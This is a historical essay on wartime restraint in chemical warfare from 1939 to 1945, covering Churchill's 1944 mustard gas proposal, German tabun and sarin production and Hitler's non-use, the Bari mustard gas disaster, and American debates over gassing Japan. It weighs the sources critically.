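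Churchill would use gas only if Britain's survival was at stake or if it would shorten the war by a year. Within those limits he wanted a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using mustard gas would benefit Britain. He thought Britain could deliver twenty tons of gas for every ton Germany delivered, and that gas could stop work at the flying-bomb sites and leave most people in the cities of the Ruhr "requiring constant medical attention". He refused to consider morality, since every army had used gas in the last war without complaint from the Church. He called the matter "simply a question of fashion", like the length of women's skirts, because bombing open cities had been forbidden in that war and everybody now did it.

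Jones and Lewis point out that Churchill believed nearly everyone recovered from gas, which makes his proposal seem a little less harsh. But he was wrong to treat his plan as a reply, because Germany had attacked London with explosives, not gas. Answering rockets with mustard gas would have broken the Protocol unless Britain could defend it as a reprisal, an argument Italy had failed to persuade the League to accept. Churchill did not try to argue this.

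Churchill wrote that the Germans had held back only because they feared retaliation, not out of scruples or affection. His best evidence was Normandy, where gas on crowded beaches would have greatly hindered the Allied landing. Dill had seen the same opportunity in 1940 for Britain to use gas against a German landing. But Churchill was guessing at German motives, and he left nerve agents out of his ratio of twenty to one because he did not know that Germany had them.

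### The planners' answer

Before he had a reply, Churchill raised part of the idea with the Crossbow Committee, the War Cabinet body that dealt with the German flying bombs and rockets. On 18 July he suggested that Britain threaten to use gas if Germany launched its rockets. Jones, who was present, recalled that some members spoke firmly against this and nobody spoke in favour. A week later Churchill demanded the report within three days. According to *Churchill's 'N' (2006)*, the Vice Chiefs of Staff had given the work to the Joint Planning Staff. The Chiefs' report is dated 26 July.

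The report advised Britain not to start using gas. Lewis (2013), in *Churchill and Gas Warfare*, stresses that its grounds were entirely military. The planners expected Germany to retaliate in kind, and thought this would hurt the Allies in France more than it helped them. The Allies were trying to advance, and mustard gas stays on the ground that an attacker has to cross. Ismay told Churchill that the Chiefs did not believe gas would have "a decisive effect on the result or the duration of the war". On that assessment, gas did not meet Churchill's second condition, that it would shorten the war by a year.

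Britain had the capacity to wage gas warfare against Germany. The report listed some 60 German cities of more than 100,000 people as targets, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that the air force had enough mustard gas to contaminate 900 square miles. Britain was the stronger side but was still deterred, more by the risk of spoiling a campaign it was already winning than by fear of losing a gas war.

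Several of the planners' other reasons were political. They worried that British civilians would resent a gas war their government could have avoided. They thought the Nazis could control a "cowed German population" under gas attack, while people in Britain would speak up. They also thought Germany might force Allied prisoners to work in contaminated areas, and they feared that relations with French civilians would suffer once people knew "that chemical warfare was first employed by us".

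That last phrase brings the norm back into a report in which the planners had set morality aside. The French would have suffered from gas whoever used it first, so the planners' concern about who did makes sense only if they expected the French to blame that side. They could take the taboo into account without sharing it, whereas Henderson had written in 1940 as a man who held the norm himself. Churchill clearly believed that some officers objected on principle and were presenting their objections as strategy, since he had asked Ismay to keep the study away from "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists". The surviving arguments do not show whether he was right.

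The report barely mentioned the Allies because Churchill had told Ismay to leave them out. He said he would "have to square Uncle Joe and the President" (Stalin and Roosevelt), but that could wait. Getting their agreement would have been difficult, because the British and American chiefs had already announced that the Allies would not use gas "unless or until the enemy does so first". Von Hippel reports that they did so after a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari in December 1943 released mustard gas from an American ship. British first use would have broken that statement and exposed American and Soviet troops to German gas on fronts where Britain did not command.

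The Chiefs also mentioned anthrax, which Churchill had not asked about. That March he had approved an order for half a million anthrax bombs from America, for use only in retaliation, but the Chiefs reported that none were available yet. In a newspaper article held in Papers Past, a writer named Parkinson thought the planners might have decided differently if the anthrax work had been a year further on. That is doubtful, since almost every objection they raised to gas also applied to anthrax.

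Churchill gave way on 29 July, writing that he was "not at all convinced by this negative report" but could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He asked the Chiefs of Staff to keep the matter under review and bring it up again "when things get worse". The first rocket to hit London, that September, carried a warhead of about one ton, far smaller than he had feared. In February 1945 the Chiefs asked for Britain to stop producing gas.

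## Germany and its nerve agents, 1939–1945

By July 1944, when Churchill asked for his study of gas attacks on German cities, Germany had secretly spent two years making nerve agents far deadlier than any chemical agent in Allied depots. Germany was losing the war but still did not use them. Fear of retaliation by Allied bombers is the best-supported reason, but the evidence is poorer than in the British case. From the autumn of 1944 the German army and the chemical firms systematically destroyed their gas records, so much of the account relies on what defendants later said at trial.

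### Tabun and sarin

On 23 December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the Leverkusen works of I.G. Farben, Germany's dominant chemical company, was looking for new insecticides when he came into contact with a spilled drop of a compound he had just made, later known as tabun. His pupils narrowed, he had trouble breathing and his head ached. According to the medical review *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a 1935 decree obliged the company to report the accident to the War Office. In 1938 Schrader's team made sarin, which is more toxic than tabun.

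Both agents block an enzyme that switches off nerve signals to muscles and glands, so the signals continue without pause. The victim drools, convulses and loses control of breathing, and can suffocate within minutes.

The factory at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau in Silesia, made tabun and filled shells with it from 1942. Concentration camp prisoners worked there with too little protection, and many suffered severe damage to their health. Accidents were frequent even among the German workers, and some were fatal. According to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*, German output of tabun reached 12,000 tons or more, while sarin came to some 60 tons and soman, a third nerve agent that the Nobel laureate Richard Kuhn prepared in 1944, to about 3. A popular article, *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*, gives the 12,000 tons as sarin.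 This must be a mistake, since *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* also gives that figure for tabun and mentions only a smaller amount of sarin.

Doglia estimates that Germany produced ten times as much gas as Japan, which implies a total of about 66,000 tons. Tabun made up less than a fifth of that. By the same estimate, Britain and the United States together produced two and a half times as much gas as Germany.

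### Unready in 1939

Germany could not have opened the war with tabun, because the factory was not yet working. The country was also short of older gases, partly because of the Versailles ban. In the 1920s the army worked on gas through a covert network of small laboratories in Germany and abroad. From 1926 to 1933 it also tested gas alongside the Red Army at Tomka, a site near Volsk on the Volga, under an agreement signed by sham companies. Germany ratified the Geneva Protocol in April 1929, during these tests, which broke the Versailles treaty but not the Protocol.

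After Hitler took power in 1933, the army expanded its research until three centres employed more than a thousand people. Industrial production took longer. The trial record in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII* dates I.G. Farben's contract to advise Orgacid, a company producing chemicals for war gases, to July 1935. An "accelerated plan" for chemical production followed in June 1938. That August, Carl Krauch, whom Hermann Göring had put in charge of the field, told Farben's Ludwigshafen plant that he would tolerate no postponement of its deadlines for several products, including mustard gas. His demand suggests that Germany did not have plenty of mustard gas a year before the war.

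Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, finds that many of the latest agents were not available in deliverable form when the war began, although the army and its chemists had no qualms about gas. It is hard to judge how far the Treaty of Versailles was to blame. The treaty held back the production of ordinary war gases for some fifteen years, and a filling plant is much harder to hide than a laboratory. But it cannot explain the slow progress of tabun. Hitler publicly renounced the treaty's military limits in 1935, Schrader discovered tabun the next year, and production began more than five years after that.

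Within days of invading Poland, Germany had an excuse to use gas. On 8 September 1939 retreating Polish troops blew up a bridge at Jasło with mustard gas mines, apparently by mistake, and injured 14 German soldiers, two of whom died. At almost the same time, Germany was giving Britain its conditional assurance about the Protocol. The incident probably prompted the German claim that Britain had supplied Poland with gas. Yet Germany did not retaliate with gas. It was winning quickly without it, and gas dropped ahead of its tanks would have contaminated ground that its own infantry had to cross.

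The Jasło casualties led to experiments on people. That autumn SS doctors at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp put mustard gas on the arms of 31 prisoners to test treatments, and infected the wounds of some of them. Wolfgang Wirth, a senior army toxicologist, swore in 1947 that he knew nothing of experiments in German camps. In 1951, during a prosecutor's investigation of one of the SS doctors, Wirth admitted that he had gone to Sachsenhausen on orders and seen the victims. His reversal is a reason to treat the rest of the German testimony with caution.

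### The Kerch quarries, 1942

The most serious allegation that Germany broke its promise comes from the Crimea. In May 1942 the German army overran the Kerch peninsula, and about 13,000 Soviet soldiers and civilians took refuge in the limestone quarries at Adzhimushkay, outside Kerch. They ran short of food and drank water collected from the ceilings, but held out underground until 30 October. Estimates of the number of survivors range from 48 to 300. Some survivors testified that the Germans had used gas.

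Franz Halder, then chief of the army General Staff, recorded in his war diary on 13 June 1942 that General Hermann Ochsner, chief of the army's chemical troops, had asked to drive out the defenders of the quarries with a non-lethal irritant gas, and that his superiors had refused. Halder was well placed to know, and in 1942 he was not defending himself in court, so the refusal was probably genuine. But it does not prove that the troops at the quarries obeyed the order for the next four and a half months.

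Other reports from Kerch are less useful. Time reported during the war that the Red Army had accused the Germans of using gas in the campaign and that Berlin denied it. The U.S. War Department bulletin *Liquid Air in German Shells* (18 June 1942) passed on a report that the Germans at Kerch had fired shells containing a liquid-air explosive, whose blast collapsed the lungs in a way that resembled gassing. If that report had any basis, witnesses could have mistaken blast injuries for gassing. Fumes from ordinary explosives could also have suffocated people in closed tunnels.

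The largest claim is that the German high command killed more than 63,000 people with poison gas at Kerch in May 1942, nearly five times the number of people in the quarries. The Pilecki Institute's catalogue entry, *Zgłoszenie przeciwko Oberkommando der Wehrmacht (OKW) ws. zabójstwa ponad 63 000 ludzi*, describes this complaint, which is in a preliminary inquiry file that the West German office investigating Nazi crimes opened in 1966.

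German troops may well have used irritant smoke or gas at Adzhimushkay, but the evidence that they used lethal war gases there is weak. Neither the British nor the Soviet government behaved as though Germany had begun a gas war. Churchill and Stalin agreed on a fresh warning in April 1943 to prevent a gas attack on the Soviet front, and did not claim that they were responding to one.

### The meeting of May 1943

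By the spring of 1943 Germany had filled shells with tabun and had lost an army at Stalingrad. On 15 May Hitler held a conference at his headquarters in East Prussia that ended with an hour on poison gas. Those attending included Albert Speer, the armaments minister; representatives of the General Staff; and Otto Ambros, an I.G. Farben chemist who headed the industry committee on chemical warfare agents. Ambros's testimony about the meeting, given at his own trial, appears in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*.

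Ambros showed Hitler a table of the General Staff's gas requirements, factory output and stocks. For most types, the factories had met less than half the requirement. Hitler was disappointed and asked, "What is the other side doing?" When Ambros explained that other countries might be able to make more mustard gas, Hitler accepted that countries with oil had the advantage, but said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros replied that he had good reason to think tabun was known abroad, because it had appeared in print in 1902 and these substances had appeared in patents. He said that if Germany used them, other countries would soon copy them and make "much larger quantities".

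In Speer's memoirs, as Dinan (2015) retells them, Ambros also pointed out that Allied journals had published nothing on phosphorus insecticides since 1939, and he argued that the Allies therefore had nerve weapons. In court Ambros claimed only that the Allies knew the chemistry and could catch up. Dinan dates the meeting to the autumn of 1943, while HistoryNet, drawing on the same memoirs, places it in May, as Ambros did.

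The Allies had neither tabun nor sarin, but Ambros was nearly right about the chemistry. In Britain, Bernard Saunders had made DFP, a related compound that can also kill, and a description of it dates from 1941. Wartime secrecy could easily explain the absence of such work from Allied journals.

Ambros was present, but he was also a defendant, and having talked Hitler out of gas warfare would make him look better to his judges. His account helped him somewhat. According to the trial record, he "may be credited with having participated in dissuading Hitler". The tribunal still convicted him for using slave labour from Auschwitz. Speer's memoirs are not independent confirmation, because he published them more than twenty years after the war, when Ambros's testimony was already in print.

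Ambros's testimony suggests that he believed what he told Hitler, though he may have exaggerated what the Allies had in order to dissuade him from using gas. He claimed in court only to have given the objective view of a technical expert. If he had deceived Hitler to prevent a gas war, he had every reason to say so.

Ambros's warning, true or false, probably changed less than popular accounts imply. Questioned by his lawyer, Ambros said that Hitler had not seemed to want to use gas, although people around him did. The next page of the transcript, on the history website PHDN, shows that the conference also discussed an army plan to expand tabun production. The plan was to go ahead, but the authorities withdrew it a few months later. Hitler is unlikely to have allowed an expansion if he had concluded in May that tabun was useless.

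Even a real monopoly on nerve agents would not have protected Germany from retaliation. The Allies would have needed time to copy tabun, since Germany had taken more than five years to get from Schrader's accident to a working factory. But they could have answered a tabun attack at once with mustard gas and phosgene, which they had in large quantities.

### Goebbels, Ley and Speer, 1944–1945

Ambros said that the advocates of gas tried again in August 1944, when Speer sent for him, and that he and Speer again opposed it. He named the advocates as propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, German Labour Front head Robert Ley and Hitler's party secretary Martin Bormann, but admitted that he had never spoken to any of them. He was therefore repeating what others had told him, quite possibly Speer, who had named the same men at Nuremberg two years earlier.

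Speer had little direct knowledge either. Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer* records his questioning by Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, on 21 June 1946. Speer said that he could not tell from his own observation whether gas warfare was coming. Associates of Goebbels and Ley had told him that the two men were discussing tabun and sarin, and he dated this to the autumn of 1944. When he testified, Goebbels and Ley were dead and Bormann had disappeared, so none of them could contradict him.

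In February 1945, after the bombing of Dresden, Goebbels urged Hitler to leave the Geneva Convention, the 1929 treaty on prisoners of war. According to Speer's testimony in the Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*, the record of the main Nuremberg trial, Goebbels wanted to fight on without regard for any international agreement, which would have included the Protocol. Nothing in the testimony shows that the proposal mentioned gas. Hitler approved, according to Speer, but the military leaders resisted and the plan failed. Speer's account is hearsay, since he had learned this from Goebbels's state secretary.

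Speer's evidence is stronger on production, which was his own ministry's responsibility. In October 1944 he wrote to Hitler asking to let the gas factories stop, arguing that air raids had made their raw materials scarce and other industries needed them. Hitler replied that production must continue whatever happened. Speer said that he secretly cut off the supplies in November, and that output slowed around the end of the year and then stopped. He told the court that his letter still existed and that Allied investigators had confirmed the stoppage.

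The stoppage of tabun production cannot explain why Germany did not use gas, because it still had more than 12,000 tons of tabun. The stoppage probably reduced total output only slightly, since the Red Army reached the Breslau area early in 1945.

Speer had much to gain from this testimony, since he was on trial for his life and had already admitted using forced labour. He also told the judges that in February 1945 he had planned to kill Hitler, Goebbels and Bormann by putting gas into the ventilation of Hitler's bunker, but had given up when he found a new four-metre chimney around the air intake. A witness named Stahl confirmed in writing that Speer had asked for the gas. Most of the rest of the story depends on Speer's word, and it helped to present him as the one minister who had resisted.

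According to Speer, all sensible army men rejected gas warfare as "utterly insane", because Allied air superiority would soon bring catastrophe on German cities that were "completely unprotected". He added that certainly no one in military circles favoured it. That is too sweeping, because Ochsner had asked for gas at Kerch, and *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* describes senior officers pressing Hitler to use sarin from early in the war. But Speer's explanation for the army's opposition is believable. It did not flatter the generals, and Legro, without relying on their good intentions, also concludes that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces.

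### Bombers, horses and shortages

Fear of retaliation fits the course of the war reasonably well. It was weakest in 1940, when the German air force was on the attack, but Germany then had few of its new agents ready and did not need gas to win. By 1943 the Allies could reach almost any German city, they had more gas, and Churchill had made his pledge to the Soviet Union.

The theory that fear of retaliation deterred Hitler explains the last weeks of the war less well. In a letter to Hitler on 29 March 1945, Speer recalled him saying eleven days earlier that if the war was lost the nation would perish too, and that there was no need to preserve even the basis for a primitive existence. A threat to German cities can hardly have restrained a man who thought this way. Speer read the letter to the Nuremberg court, and it is one of the few pieces of evidence about Hitler's attitude that date from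 before the surrender.

Other factors may have prevented a gas attack by then. Speer testified that traffic had fallen to between 20 and 50 per cent of normal, and that arms production had practically ended by the middle of March. He also said that officials were quietly ignoring Hitler's policies from January, although soldiers still expected severe punishment for disobeying orders to destroy bridges. Commanders might have stalled if Hitler had ordered the use of gas, but there is no good evidence that he ever did.

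When Jackson suggested that Speer had opposed gas because Germany would have got the worst of it, Speer answered, "No, not only that." He said that with defeat certain, Germany must commit no international crimes that its enemies could later hold against the German people, and that this had decided the issue. As a defendant, he could be expected to say something like this. But if he was telling the truth, he feared the peace settlement as well as the bombers, and a theory about retaliation in kind does not explain his fear of the settlement.

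Göring is supposed to have given a simpler explanation at Nuremberg. According to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen*, he blamed the German army's dependence on horses. In a fuller version that the blogger coolbert (2016) copied, he said nobody had managed to make a gas mask that let a horse breathe well enough to pull a cart. That version calls the unused weapon "Gas Blau", which coolbert doubts was a poison, so the anecdote has probably changed in the retelling.

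The armies of the First World War also relied on horses, yet they used gas. German gas on a Normandy beach would have done little harm to German horses behind the lines, but Allied gas used in reply would have endangered them. Horses therefore mattered mainly because they gave Germany another reason to fear retaliation.

Legro names a growing shortage of raw materials as one reason why Germany gave gas less priority, and Ambros's table of May 1943 supports this. But the General Staff was estimating its needs for a long gas war on several fronts, and a few thousand tons of tabun would have been ample for one beach or sector. Germany had also made about twice as much gas as Britain, if Doglia's estimate is right. Its shortage was serious mainly because it would have had to fight Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union at once.

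Protection was also poor. Speer, who told the court he was not an expert, said he knew of no respirator that worked against tabun or sarin, so German troops could not have used either agent safely at close quarters. Civilians in bombed cities were certainly vulnerable.

There is little evidence that German officers disliked gas itself. The officers Speer described feared the consequences, and Ochsner saw no objection to using gas on people trapped underground. Legro's wider theory explains wartime restraint by the habits of military organisations, but this essay stresses supply, early victories and fear.

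Many writers have looked to Hitler's past to explain why he did not use gas. Allied mustard gas injured him near Ypres on the night of 13–14 October 1918, and *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* lists this among the possible reasons for his restraint. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* finds little or no solid evidence of a connection. Hitler's conduct in 1944 also casts doubt on it. That March his health commissioner, Karl Brandt, issued an order from him stressing that experiments with war gases were urgent, according to an article on the Nazi pathologist *Hans Wolfgang Sachs (1912–2000)*. In October Speer gave him a respectable economic reason to close the gas factories, but he insisted on keeping them open.

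### The extermination camps

The same regime murdered millions of people with gas. At Auschwitz, Majdanek, Sobibor, Treblinka and other killing sites, it used hydrogen cyanide, sold as Zyklon B, or carbon monoxide to kill Jews, Sinti and Roma. It also gassed disabled and sick people. Hitler and his government therefore had no general moral objection to killing with gas.

The Germans also killed people with gas close to the front. In the summer of 1942, during the siege of the Adzhimushkay quarries, a German murder squad killed Jews from Kerch at an anti-tank trench near Adzhimushkay village. Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial and research centre, reports that the Germans shot most of them at the trench, and that German and Soviet witnesses described others suffocating in gas vans on the way there.

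The camp gases were useless as battlefield weapons because both disperse too quickly in the open. But SS doctors also used war gases on prisoners. At the Natzweiler camp in Alsace, the anatomist August Hirt tested mustard gas on prisoners in 1942 and 1943 with Heinrich Himmler's approval. The article on Sachs gives about 50 deaths among Russian, Czech and German prisoners, although historians have names for only three who died in December 1942.

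A narrower standard could still have existed, one that ruled out gas between armies but allowed it against people the regime had already decided to kill. Germany twice promised its enemies that it would not use gas first, and some officers may have taken the promise seriously. But there is no German document comparable to Henderson's protest of 1940 to show that anyone in authority opposed using gas even where it would not have led to retaliation.

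The Soviet case helps to separate the effect of fear from that of racial contempt, which the Japanese evidence does not fully do. Nazi leaders regarded Russians as inferior and let Soviet prisoners of war die in enormous numbers. If contempt had been enough to bring about gas warfare, the Red Army should have been its first target. German doctors did expose captured Russians to mustard gas at Natzweiler. But apart from whatever happened at Kerch, the German army did not use gas against Russian soldiers who were still fighting, and those soldiers had gas of their own and a British promise of retaliation.

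## The United States and the decision not to use gas against Japan, 1942–1945

By the summer of 1945 the United States was freer to use gas than any other major power had been during the war. It had never ratified the Protocol, Germany had surrendered, and Japan had made only about one-eighteenth as much gas as the United States. Gas also suited the fighting, because Japanese soldiers fought from caves and bunkers and rarely surrendered. If law and fear of retaliation had been the only restraints on governments, the United States would be expected to have used gas. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wanted to use it, but his proposal apparently never reached the president.

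### Silence, then a pledge

Soon after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Secretary of State Cordell Hull proposed that the United States declare it would observe the ban on gas. Navy Secretary Frank Knox agreed, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson objected in February 1942. Barton Bernstein quotes his reasons in *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985). Stimson expected a declaration to start a public debate that would delay gas production and make the country look weak to Germany and Japan. He argued that both had broken treaties before and that only fear of American retaliation would deter them. For the time being he wanted to "keep our mouths tight shut". Bunn suspects Stimson's main worry was that the army could not yet retaliate.

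The army was unprepared. In the mid-1930s its Chemical Warfare Service had about 500 soldiers and an average budget of $1.5 million a year. In 1942 the service received a billion dollars and employed more than 60,000 people, though it also made incendiary bombs and flamethrowers.

Roosevelt spoke out anyway in June 1942 with his warning to Japan over China. On 8 June 1943 he went further, saying that the United States would "under no circumstances" use gas unless its enemies did so first. Gas, he said, had been "outlawed by the general opinion of civilized mankind". He promised "full and swift retaliation in kind" for gas used against any of the United Nations, the wartime alliance against the Axis, and threatened munitions centres, seaports and other military targets. Berlin radio denied that the Axis planned to use gas and accused the "Anglo-Saxons" of preparing an alibi to use it themselves,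 according to the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943).

Roosevelt did not mention the Protocol, although his phrase about general opinion closely follows its preamble. Unlike Britain's obligation, his pledge protected Japan, which was not a party to the Protocol. It was also easier to undo, since a president could withdraw it at any time.

Roosevelt disliked gas even before the war. In 1937 he vetoed a bill that would have renamed the Chemical Warfare Service the Chemical Corps, calling the use of chemicals in war "inhuman and contrary to what modern civilization should stand for". Bernstein argues that Roosevelt's known opposition discouraged some military planners from seriously considering first use, so they never wrote staff papers in which they might have pressed him to change his mind.

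Roosevelt did not keep his promise to retaliate if Japan used gas against China. Reports of attacks continued, but he and his advisers treated them as the acts of local commanders. Bernstein thinks they were right, but this is hard to accept, because the Japanese high command's Directive 452 of 1939 had ordered field units to use mustard gas and lewisite. In *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon finds that American conduct sometimes conflicted with American declarations; China was probably the clearest example.

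### The mustard gas at Bari

To keep its promise of retaliation, the United States needed gas close to the enemy. Allied intelligence feared that Germany would use gas against the landings in Italy, so the American military shipped stocks there. The cargo ship *John Harvey* carried 2,000 mustard gas bombs, each holding 60 to 70 pounds of mustard gas, according to HistoryNet. That comes to about 60 tons, roughly a fifth of what Italy had dropped on Ethiopia. HistoryNet also writes that intelligence reports had mentioned tabun, but that is doubtful, since the Allies did not identify Germany's nerve agents until they captured some near the end of the war.

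The *John Harvey* sailed from Oran in Algeria by way of Sicily to Bari, a port on Italy's Adriatic coast, and arrived on 28 November 1943, according to the Military Health System's *Mustard Disaster at Bari* (2015), a US Defense Department account. The inner harbour was full, so the ship had to wait at a crowded outer pier, with one ship moored on one side and three on the other. Few people knew what it was carrying, and nobody gave it priority for unloading. Even its captain had not been formally told about the cargo, according to HistoryNet.

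German bombers attacked at 7.20 in the evening on 2 December, while the *John Harvey* was still waiting. The ship blew up, and nobody on board survived to warn the port. An offshore breeze carried most of the gas out to sea, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Naval Armed Guard at Bari, Italy*, but some dissolved in the oil floating on the harbour, where men from the sunken ships were in the water. Some also drifted over the town.

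The hospitals admitted more than 800 people after the raid. The Naval History and Heritage Command counts 628 mustard gas casualties among them and 69 deaths caused wholly or partly by the gas. The Naval Historical Society of Australia gives 617 casualties and about 100 deaths among servicemen and merchant seamen. It also estimates that 1,000 civilians were injured, but nobody recorded how many of them died. Even by the lower American death count, 11 per cent of the mustard casualties died, compared with about 3 per cent of the British soldiers listed as gassed in the First World War.

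Poor treatment probably caused some of these deaths. Mustard gas keeps injuring the skin until somebody washes it off, and the medical staff did not know that the oil on their patients contained it. Some senior officers knew about the gas. On 3 December the Royal Navy's commander for the area warned of "danger of gas to dock and town if wind shifts", in a message printed by Ghost Bombers, a website on the German air force. But the port authority refused to release information without permission from its superiors, and almost a week passed before a chemical warfare expert identified the gas. The War Department soon confirmed to Lieutenant Colonel Alexander, who was investigating the deaths, that the ship had carried mustard gas, according to Historic Wings (2012), an aviation history blog.

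People in Bari at first mistook the accidental release of the Allies' own gas for a German attack. They learned otherwise when somebody recovered a bomb casing with American markings from the harbour bed. The mistake was dangerous because Roosevelt had promised only six months earlier to answer a German gas attack swiftly and with gas.

The Allies kept the gas at Bari secret until well after the war. The U.S. Army Heritage and Education Center's bibliography *Chemical Warfare, WWII* lists a letter published in April 1944 in which the Army's public relations director explained, without mentioning gas, why news of the raid had been delayed.

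The shipment was legal, and would have been even for a party to the Protocol. The Allies may have kept it secret for fear that Germany would take it as preparation for a gas attack. But Roosevelt had already threatened Germany publicly, and a stock the Germans did not know about could hardly strengthen that threat. Patients died because the doctors in Bari were not told about the shipment.

### Tarawa and the risk in Europe

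Less than two weeks before the Bari raid, American forces suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days while capturing the Pacific atoll of Tarawa. In mid-December, Major General William Porter, head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked his superiors to start using gas. He wrote that the United States had "an overwhelming advantage in the use of gas" and that its control of the air removed any danger of Japanese reprisals.

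The *New York Daily News* and the *Washington Times-Herald* agreed with him in an editorial headed "We Should Have Used Gas at Tarawa". *Time*'s "Should the U.S. Use Gas?" replied that Americans were right to oppose gas "but for the wrong reasons". About three-quarters of the public opposed using gas first.

Major General Thomas Handy of the Army's Operations Division turned Porter down on military grounds. The Allies were preparing to land in France, and gas in the Pacific might "provide the Germans with an excuse for using gas as a defensive weapon". An Army chemical warfare expert later estimated that German gas could have delayed that landing by six months. Japan therefore benefited from Germany's ability to retaliate, even though it could do little to retaliate itself.

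The British were so worried about giving Germany an excuse to use gas that they objected to white phosphorus, which makes smoke and also burns people but was not normally considered gas. Shortly before the Normandy landing, their military chiefs warned that General Dwight Eisenhower's plan to use it might breach the Protocol if he aimed it at troops. The Protocol bound Britain but not the United States. Eisenhower refused to change the plan, and the assault on the beaches was over by the time the dispute reached Churchill on 21 June 1944.

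Some Americans campaigning to stop the murder of Europe's Jews urged Roosevelt to extend his threat, and to warn Germany that the United States would use gas unless the killing in the camps ended. According to Bernstein, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, replied that the matter was not in "their cognizance". Roosevelt had promised to retaliate if gas was used against the Allies, and his government evidently did not think this covered the gassing in the camps.

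### Marshall's case for limited use

After heavy losses on Iwo Jima in February and March 1945, Marshall wanted to use gas on Okinawa before American troops landed there. He later said that the gas would have driven civilians to a remote part of the island and kept the Japanese in gas masks for about a week, leaving them too weak to resist. He said that the main obstacle had been the British, who feared that Germany would use gas in the last weeks of the war in Europe. Bernstein found no record that Marshall discussed the plan with Roosevelt, who died on 12 April, so the explanation rests on Marshall's memory.

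Germany's surrender in May removed the British objection. General Joseph Stilwell, who had doubted some of the early gas reports while military attaché in China, recommended using gas in the invasion of Japan. "We are not bound in any way not to use it," he wrote, which was legally true but ignored Roosevelt's pledge. He proposed attacking only military targets to avoid the stigma of gassing civilians.

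Marshall put a similar case to Stimson on 29 May. He said the gas "did not need to be our newest and most potent" and suggested mustard. American forces would use it to "drench" and "sicken" the last Japanese holding out in places of no other military importance. He argued that gas was no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers, and that the Americans need not use it on civilians.

At the same meeting Marshall advised using the atomic bomb first on a military target such as a naval base. If that failed, he wanted the Americans to warn people to leave factory districts before bombing them. Two days later the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, agreed that the best target would be a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. Marshall's main concern was to spare civilians, while the norm against gas protected soldiers as well, which helps explain why he was willing to break it.

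He had strong support. General Douglas MacArthur, the Army's commander in the Pacific, saw no reason not to use gas against Japan itself at once, and said he would use "any kind of gas". John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, wanted to reconsider the policy because rising losses in cave fighting might make the public demand gas. Time's *Blood Gas Morality* reported a consensus among military thinkers that pouring gas into caves would save Allied lives. It also estimated that at least 175,000 Americans would die in an invasion, based on Japan's supposed 1,750,000 men under arms and the ratio on Okinawa, where the Americans had lost one man for every ten Japanese killed.

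In early June the Operations Division wrote a paper for Marshall claiming that gas would save American lives and that the British no longer feared German retaliation. The paper said Japan might retaliate against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, but "only to a limited extent". The planners admitted that American use of gas would weaken the moral restraint on it. They thought this hardly mattered, because they expected any future enemy to use chemical and biological weapons against the United States from the first day of a war.

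Marshall sent the paper to the other service chiefs. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, answered sharply on 20 June that Roosevelt had categorically ruled out first use. Leahy had told Roosevelt the year before that gas and germ warfare "would violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of". Bernstein found no reply from the heads of the Navy and the Army Air Forces. A briefing paper for the Potsdam Conference in July noted that the Joint Chiefs had discussed a change of policy only informally and that a decision would have to come from "the highest level". Marshall apparently never asked President Harry Truman to make that decision.

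### The invasion plan

American planners also worked out how to use gas on a much larger scale. openDemocracy's *By any means necessary* describes a document that set out an "initial gas blitz" on Japanese cities. Long-range bombers would start with Tokyo fifteen days before the landings and deliver more than 56,000 tons of gas bombs in a little over two weeks. Once the troops landed, tactical aircraft would drop nearly 9,000 tons on the defenders in the first fifteen days and just under 5,000 tons every thirty days after that. Howitzers and mortars would add 45 tons a day.

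If the bombs resembled those on the *John Harvey*, gas made up about two-thirds of their weight. The attack on the cities alone would then have used more than a quarter of the 135,000 tons of chemical agents that the United States produced during the war. Such an attack would have gone far beyond Marshall's proposal to use gas against the last pockets of resistance.

A message copied to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1997) attributes to the Chemical Corps a forecast that this attack would cause 5 million deaths and 5 million other casualties. The service did not take that name until 1946, and the message gives little basis for the numbers, so they are weak evidence of what planners expected in 1945. Still, the scale of the plan suggests that planners expected enormous civilian losses.

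The United States would have had to move far more gas to the Pacific to carry out the plan. For much of the war it kept only small stocks overseas. It had enough in the central Pacific for one attack on an area the size of Iwo Jima, and enough in the southwest Pacific for five days. Porter and his deputy thought that fast ships and aircraft could bring more from the United States. According to the mailing-list message, almost 145,000 tons of gas shells would have been ready by the time of the invasion. That figure is hard to reconcile with such small stocks unless the United States had begun moving very large amounts of gas late in the war.

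### Why nobody acted on the proposals

Roosevelt's pledge was the most immediate obstacle, because it meant that only the president could approve first use. The other services also gave Marshall little support. Admiral Ernest King, the chief of naval operations, held that "hit for hit and pound for pound" no chemical was as effective as high explosive. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, had already rejected a plan to starve Japan that included spraying mustard gas on its rice fields. His staff thought bombing industry and other targets would bring quicker and more certain results.

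The Allies were another obstacle. The Operations Division wanted Truman to discuss gas with Stalin at Potsdam and afterwards with Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader. China was the country most exposed to Japanese retaliation, and Roosevelt had threatened Japan in 1942 to protect the Chinese from gas. If the United States had used gas first to save American soldiers, it would have put Chinese civilians at risk.

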